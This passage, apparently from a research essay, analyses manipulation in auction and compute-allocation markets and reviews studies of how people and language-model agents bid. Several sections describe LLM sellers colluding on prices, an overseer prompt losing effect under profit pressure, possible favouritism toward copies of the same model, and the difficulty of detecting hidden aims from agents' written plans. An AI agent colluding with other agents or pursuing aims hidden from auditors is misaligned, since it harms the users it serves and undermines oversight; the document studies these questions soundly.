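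Several types of chip can make the market bossy, because a team's total charge no longer determines the price of each type. Suppose there are 10 chips of each of two types. A wants all of them but bids only 30 credits for each type. B wants 4 of the first type, C wants 4 of the second, and both have plenty of credits. Each chip costs 5 credits, so A gets 6 of each type and pays 60 in total, while B and C pay 20 each. If A instead bids 36 for the first type and 24 for the second, the prices become 6 and 4. A still gets 6 of each type for 60, but B now pays 24 and C pays 16. A can do this only if it is large enough to move prices, and the automated bidder makes it harder by splitting each team's spending between the types.

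A more serious problem is that teams bid for the chips they request but pay only for the chips their jobs occupy. Sivan and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this with a job that is very unlikely to start and will fail immediately if it does. In the example with B and C, suppose team D submits a job that needs all 10 chips and bids 10 credits. The price rises from 4 to 5, so B and C each get only 4 chips instead of 5 for the same 20 credits. D gets a quota of 2 chips, which is too few for its job to start, and pays nothing.

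The replay test catches this only if the operator defines D's allocation as the chips D occupies, not as its quota. D's quota has risen from 0 to 2, so a test that compares quotas would discard the change at step 3. D occupies no chips and pays nothing in both cases, so a test that compares occupied chips shows that the deployed system is bossy.

The minimum affordable duration limits how far D can push up the price, because a team can bid only an amount it could keep paying for the next 120 minutes. If D's bid of 10 credits is a rate per minute, D needs about 1,200 credits, ignoring its income. But D never has to spend them, so it can repeat the bid indefinitely. Capping each team's bids at a multiple of its income also limits how far D can raise the price, but doing so still costs D nothing.

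Google relies partly on company policy, which forbids teams from deliberately disrupting each other. Sivan and colleagues discuss two further remedies for markets whose users are less cooperative. One is to charge teams for all the chips allocated to them, even those they don't use. D would then pay 10 credits for its idle quota. But this would also penalize honest teams when they can't use their quota. In about 10% of cases, there is too much competition for chips in the location a job needs, and in about 1%, the free chips aren't connected in the right arrangement. Google has recently moved more of the scheduling into the market, which should make such cases less common.

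The other remedy is VCG payments. If some other job were withdrawn, a job that needs every chip would rarely run in its place, so its bid would rarely raise anyone's payment. Sivan and colleagues worry that users would find the prices hard to understand, since each job would have its own price. VCG payments would also make a new kind of bossy behaviour possible, because a small job that narrowly missed out would help set the payments of the jobs that ran.

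Sivan and colleagues describe another manipulation, in which a pool gains from controlling its own currency. Suppose a pool issues 1,000 credits an hour, each worth one standard unit, and its teams save 10,000 of them. If the pool then issues only 100 an hour, each credit becomes worth 10 units, and the savings are worth 100,000 units. The replay test isn't designed to find this, because the pool improves its own position.

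#### Running the test at Google

The marketplace is unusually well suited to replay because RunAuction, the function that calculates prices and quotas, depends only on its inputs, and Google stores all its inputs and outputs. Engineers already replay past rounds to investigate incidents and to check every change to the system against earlier results. They could add a nonbossiness test to these checks with little extra work.

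However, rerunning RunAuction alone would miss D's job, because the scheduler decides which jobs start and a separate process charges the teams. The test has to include both. It should change only what a team controls, such as its jobs, their queue order and their maximum prices, and let the automated bidder compute the new bids. Otherwise, it might report violations that no team could cause, or miss some that a team could cause with an ordinary-looking job.

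## What people and language models do when their own result is settled

A replay test can show that agents are able to change each other's results without changing their own, but not whether they would. To show a secondary preference, a study must find that when subjects know their own result is settled, their choices depend on who else gains or loses. A few experiments with people come close to showing this, but published studies of language models mostly show errors or ordinary self-interest.

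### Spectrum auctions

In August 2020, three telecommunications groups bid for 5G radio frequencies in Israel. Cellcom paid 30% more than Pelephone for a worse bundle, and 80% more than Partner. That evening, Cellcom's chief executive tweeted that the company had chosen not to hurt the others, but "they chose to hurt us". Cellcom went to court, claiming that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding, and lost. Aradhye and colleagues describe this case and Switzerland's 2012 auction, in which Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for a worse bundle. After Austria's 2013 auction raised a surprising €2 billion, a senior official at the regulator attributed the price to the bidders' "consistently offensive strategy".

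Aradhye and his co-authors explain how such bidding can cost a company nothing in a combinatorial clock auction, where companies bid for bundles as prices rise and can then submit more bids in a final sealed round. A company can make one final bid that guarantees it the bundle it already has. If the first stage has allocated everything, any further bids it makes can only raise what the others pay, as with the losing bidder in a second-price auction.

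A gap between two companies' bills doesn't prove spite, though. Suppose a seller uses VCG payments to sell two identical licences. A values its first licence at 10 and a second at 8, while B values one licence at 9 and has no use for another. Each gets one. B pays 8 because A would have valued B's licence at 8, and A pays nothing because B doesn't want a second licence. The bills would be the same if A valued a second licence at only 2 but bid 8 to hurt B.

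The companies also compete for customers after the auction. A rival that has overpaid for its licence may have less to spend on its network, so a company could profit from raising the rival's price. That would be ordinary self-interest, and the prices alone don't show whether a company acted from self-interest or from a wish to do harm.

### Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, the players don't compete afterwards and the experimenter knows what the item is worth to each of them. *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, by Cooper and Fang, reports an experiment in which bidders received signals about how much their rivals valued the item. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought their rival's value was similar to their own, while large overbids were more common when they thought it was much higher. The large overbids fit spite, because a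 bidder with a much lower value than the rival can raise the price the rival pays with little risk of winning. Some risk remained, however, so a bad guess or a strong desire to win could produce the same bid.

In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) removed the risk that a bidder would win by raising a losing bid. In groups of three, 48 students in Maastricht each took part in 16 auctions. They made a first bid, learned the highest first bid and then made a final bid, which could not be lower than their first. The final bids counted under second-price rules. Anyone who didn't win could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so there was often no reason to try to win. Bidders who stayed below the highest first bid were certain to lose, and raising their bids up to that point could only cost the winner money.

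In 383 of the 768 cases, the final bid was below the highest first bid. For these cases, Kimbrough and Reiss calculated each bidder's raise as a share of the most it could have raised its bid without risking a win. In nearly 70% of them, the bidder had done either no harm or as much as possible. Of the 45 students who had the opportunity, 5 did the maximum harm every time and 6 never did any. About 73% showed no significant trend over the session, and 10 of the other 12 became more spiteful. The amount of money at stake for the winner made no measurable difference.

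This is good evidence of secondary preferences in some people. Kimbrough and Reiss argue that indifferent students would have spread their bids evenly over the available range. Revenge is an unlikely motive, because a winner couldn't tell whether a high price was due to spite or to honest competition. The students who did no harm are harder to interpret. Resubmitting the first bid took no thought, so some of them may not have cared either way. The experiment also could not detect kindness, because nobody could lower a bid.

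Fischer, Güth and colleagues allowed for both in *Auctions with Leaks About Early Bids*. Two people bid one after the other, and the second sees the first bid with a probability that both know. In a second-price auction, a second bidder who sees a bid above their own value would lose money by winning, and any losing bid only sets the price the other bidder pays. In the experiment, people in this position mostly bid their value, just below the first bid, or zero, and different people favoured different choices fairly consistently.

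Fischer and colleagues also work out what happens if the first bidder expects one of these choices and adapts to it. The table shows the results of their formulas when values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and there is a 50% chance of a leak.

| Second bidder's choice when sure to lose | First bidder's expected gain | Second bidder's expected gain | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
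| its own value | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| just below the first bid | 0.111 | 0.241 | 0.296 |
| zero | 0.292 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

A first bidder that expects spite bids only two-thirds of its value, which lets the second bidder win more often and more cheaply. A first bidder that expects kindness bids above its value, because if its bid leaks, it will get the item for nothing. So a second bidder known to be spiteful does better than one known to be honest, and one known to be kind does worse. Harm that costs a bidder nothing in one auction may therefore be profitable over many, if the others can learn who is responsible. Bidders in the Maastricht experiment could not learn this, because they were anonymous and their groups changed.

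The laboratory evidence shows that at least some people will change what others receive, to help or to harm them, when their own result stays the same. This fits Bartling and Netzer's earlier finding that much of the overbidding in their second-price auctions disappeared when the opponent was a computer.

### How honestly language models bid

Experiments with language models have mainly tested whether the models identify honest bidding as the best strategy. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which all three bidders used the same model. Each bidder had a private value between 0 and 49 and was told to maximise its expected profit. In second-price auctions, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from its values by an average of 0.2% of the average value. The difference was 3.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.7% for GPT-4o, 9.7%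 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 54.9% for the small model Llama-3-8B. It was about 5.7% for people, a figure the researchers reconstructed from published summaries of earlier experiments.

The errors also differed in direction. About 92% of people's dishonest bids were too high. Among bids more than 2% away from the bidder's value, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two-thirds of Claude's were too high.

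In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) compared this auction with an ascending clock auction, in which bidders decide at each price whether to stay in. They chose older models that still make enough mistakes for a change of format to matter.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
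| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The wording of the prompt also had large effects. Across the four models, the average size of the error in sealed bids fell from 3.20 to 1.95 when Zhu and colleagues explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, and to 1.29 when they described what happens after winning and after losing. Both improvements fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for all 20 prompts they tried. Telling the models to think about the other bidders increased the error from 3.16 to 3.93, and telling them to be averse to risk increased it to 4.71, although attitudes to risk don't change the best bid.

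Four newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) bid almost exactly their values, with an average error of 0.03. But when a reworded prompt described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to 8.7. In many of these cases it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that type. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

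None of these bids reveals a secondary preference, because the bidders didn't know what their rivals would bid and the experiments never varied who the rivals were. A bid that is too low can look like kindness. Suppose a bidder with a value of 30 bids 27 against two honest rivals whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 49. It loses about 0.10 on average by missing some profitable purchases. But it is the second-highest bidder nearly half the time, so its mistake saves the winners about 1.35 on average. People's overbids raise what the winners pay and can look like spite.

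Zhu and colleagues' matching experiment gives a clearer example of error. Four students, each played by a language model, ranked four schools under deferred acceptance. The schools' priority lists had none of the cycles that make deferred acceptance bossy, so no secondary preference could justify a dishonest ranking. The models still put 1% to 8% of school pairs in the wrong order. A sentence explaining that a rejection only moves an application to the next school reduced the average error rate from 4.2% to 0.2%.

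### Collusion and cooperation

Language models that trade with each other repeatedly sometimes coordinate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot of metal was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, and every agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The main experiments used GPT-4.1. The researchers varied whether sellers could message each other, whether the prompt warned them of an overseer, and whether it included a message from a chief executive demanding high margins.

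The last column of the table is an estimate, found by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate sales, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
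| Messages, an overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

Sellers that could exchange messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they seem to have lost so many sales that they earned less. The uncertainty ranges for profit overlap, so the drop in profit may be partly due to chance. Pressure for profit raised prices much further, and under that pressure the overseer made almost no difference. The chief executive wrote that management would score sellers on the average price of their sales and decommission those with poor margins, so charging more and selling less was a reasonable response.

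In both cases, a seller's own profit or score depended on its choice, so the results are evidence about how sellers pursue their own interest, with varying success, not about what they do when they have nothing at stake.

Agrawal and colleagues also looked for signs that models favour copies of themselves, by combining three GPT-4.1 sellers with two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. The average price was 91.44 with only GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.63 with only Claude sellers and 89.37 with the mixture. If each seller behaved as it did among copies of itself, the expected average for the mixture would be about 90.3, and the difference from the observed price is well within the margin of error. Claude sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers, so the two models could easily end up in separate groups without either favouring copies of itself. A test of favouritism would have to make a seller choose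 between helping a copy and helping a different model when its own profit was the same.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* that high prices and tiny price cuts are weak evidence of collusion among agents that often fail to reach competitive prices anyway. Agrawal and colleagues give repeated one-cent price cuts as an example of how sellers might signal a wish to cooperate, but Struski and colleagues found GPT-5.4 agents making one-cent improvements round after round in a market where this mostly stopped them from trading. The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and perfect competition would have produced six trades per round at a price of 2. Depending on the round, GPT-5.4 agents achieved 36–67% of the possible gains from trade, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 58–83%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini agents 79–91%.

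Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report behaviour closer to concern for others. In one of their games, two Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2, and each gets a share proportional to its bid. If both maximise their immediate profit, each bids 0.5 and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares but each gains 0.9. When the prompt described a ten-round game and explained the benefits of low bids, the agents cut their bids and came close to the best joint result.

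Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a formula in which each agent puts some weight on the others' payoffs. The weight falls as the final round approaches, and drops close to zero once another agent stops cooperating. This looks more like a strategy than a preference. In the last round, an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could raise its bid to about 0.35 and gain 1.21 instead of 0.90, at its partner's expense. An agent that cared about its partner for the partner's own sake would have as much reason to hold back in the last round as in the first. The prompt also included advice to bid low and punish anyone who exploited this, so much of the cooperation may come from following instructions.

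### What training leaves undecided

There is still a theoretical reason to expect secondary tendencies in trained agents. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that earns more reward. If an agent is rewarded for its own profit and is certain to lose, bids of 0, 7 and 9.99 all earn nothing. The reward does not directly favour any of them, so something else must determine which bid the agent makes.

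The mathematics is simple for a common form of training that penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let π₀(b) be the probability that the starting model makes report b, R(b) the expected reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this kind of training makes report b with a probability proportional to

π₀(b) × exp(R(b)/β).

If two reports earn the same reward, the exponential term is the same for both, so their relative probability stays as it was before training. Suppose the starting model bids 0 nine times as often as 7 when it is sure to lose to a copy of itself. The ideal trained model still bids 0 nine times as often as 7, however long training lasts.

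The reward does favor honest bids when an agent is uncertain about its rivals' bids. Suppose B values the slot at 7 and A's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Bidding 0 instead of 7 then lowers B's average payoff by 2.45, while bidding 6 lowers it by only 0.05. With β at 0.5, training makes a bid of 0 about 134 times less likely relative to a bid of 7, but makes a bid of 6 only about 10% less likely. An agent trained in such auctions should learn to bid roughly honestly. It may keep this habit when it can see that it will lose, but the reward does not give it a reason to.

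Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents support the first half of the argument, that reward can leave losing bids undecided. Once the agent with the lower value lost every round, it could learn nothing more about which bid was better, so its bids depended on what had happened earlier. But these agents began with no habits and no information about who their rivals were, so they don't show that a preference about others will determine those bids.

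Language models carry habits suited to one kind of auction into another. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of the first-price auctions in Zhu and colleagues' data, where this is sensible, and in 68% of the second-price auctions, where it is a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 similarly used a first-price formula in a second-price auction. In both cases the habit persisted even though it reduced the agent's expected profit, so a habit that doesn't reduce profit should be at least as likely to persist.

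Such habits might depend on who the rival is, but this is an open question. If a developer trained agents in teams with a shared reward, an agent would have good reason to lower a teammate's price, and could continue to do so in a market where its user cared only about their own job. Training in zero-sum games could instead lead agents to raise a rival's price. Both possibilities are speculative, but either could happen without the developer intending it or the user noticing.

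### Looking for hidden aims in an agent's reasons

A developer could try to find an agent's hidden aim by reading its explanations. Zhu and colleagues collected 21,990 short plans that models wrote before they acted. In sealed second-price auctions, when a plan included an amount, the bid nearly always matched it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

The reasons in the plans were less informative. The prompt explaining that a bid doesn't set the bidder's own price improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written in response repeated the explanation. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43% but didn't detectably improve the bids. Zhu and colleagues point out that these measures cover what the models write, which may differ from the underlying computation.

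Agrawal and colleagues got a similar result when they had another model score the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination. The model found signs even among sellers who couldn't exchange messages. But these sellers didn't charge more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds, so an auditor who relied on the scores alone would have overestimated the harm.

A secondary aim could also affect a bid without appearing in the agent's written plan. "I can't win, so I will bid low" adequately explains a bid of 0, even if the agent would have written something else about a different rival. One plan can't show whether a secondary aim affected the bid, but comparing bids against different rivals could.

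### An experiment that would settle the matter

The experiment should use a second-price auction in which the agent's value is 7 and a rival has already made a binding bid of 10. The prompt should give both numbers and state that the agent loses and pays nothing if it bids below 10. This design combines the public high bid from Maastricht with the freedom to bid low that Fischer and colleagues allowed. The agent should bid only once, so that it has no earlier bid to repeat and no reputation to build.

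The researchers would then change only the description of the rival. It could be a copy of the same model, a model from another company, an agent working for the same user, a person or, as in Bartling and Netzer's experiment, a recorded bid with nobody behind it. In *Competition Between Friends and Foes*, Mill and Morgan (2020) tested a similar idea with people by having supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton bid against each other. But they used a first-price auction, where changing a bid also changes the bidder's own prospects.

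A low losing bid helps the winner and hurts the seller, so the experiment must also vary who receives the money. It could go to a named company in some rounds and to nobody in others. Researchers should also change irrelevant details, such as the rival's ID number, to measure how much wording alone changes the bids.

| Losing bids | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 7 against every rival | a habit of honest bidding |
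| varied, but with the same spread against every rival | indifference or error |
| different after irrelevant changes in wording | sensitivity to the prompt |
| lower when the winner is a copy, whoever gets the money | a preference for helping copies |
| lower only when a particular seller gets the money | a preference about the seller |

Bids above 10 would show that the agent had misunderstood the auction. As a further check, the researchers could offer the agent a slot at a fixed price of 8, with the same descriptions of the rival. The agent should refuse by reporting a number below 8, and how far below can't affect anyone. If its reports still varied with the rival's identity, the description would be influencing them for some reason other than their effect on the rival.

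If losing bids typically vary by about 3, about 140 independent bids for each description would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 between the averages. Asking the same question 140 times would not be enough, because the answers might not be independent. In Zhu and colleagues' data, about 40% of the plans for sealed bids were exact copies of others from the same model, prompt and value. The researchers should use many different pairs of values and several versions of the prompt. They should also set some auctions within realistic tasks, such as booking time on a cluster, because an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in an experiment.

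If the bids did depend on the rival, a small fee for any bid other than 7 would show how strong the preference was. An agent with a purely secondary preference would return to bidding 7 at a fee of 0.01 if it was trying to save money for its user. An agent that still paid 0.35 to bid 0 and lower a copy's payment by 7 would be putting a weight of at least 0.05 on the copy's gain. It might also give up small gains of its own to help the copy under posted prices.
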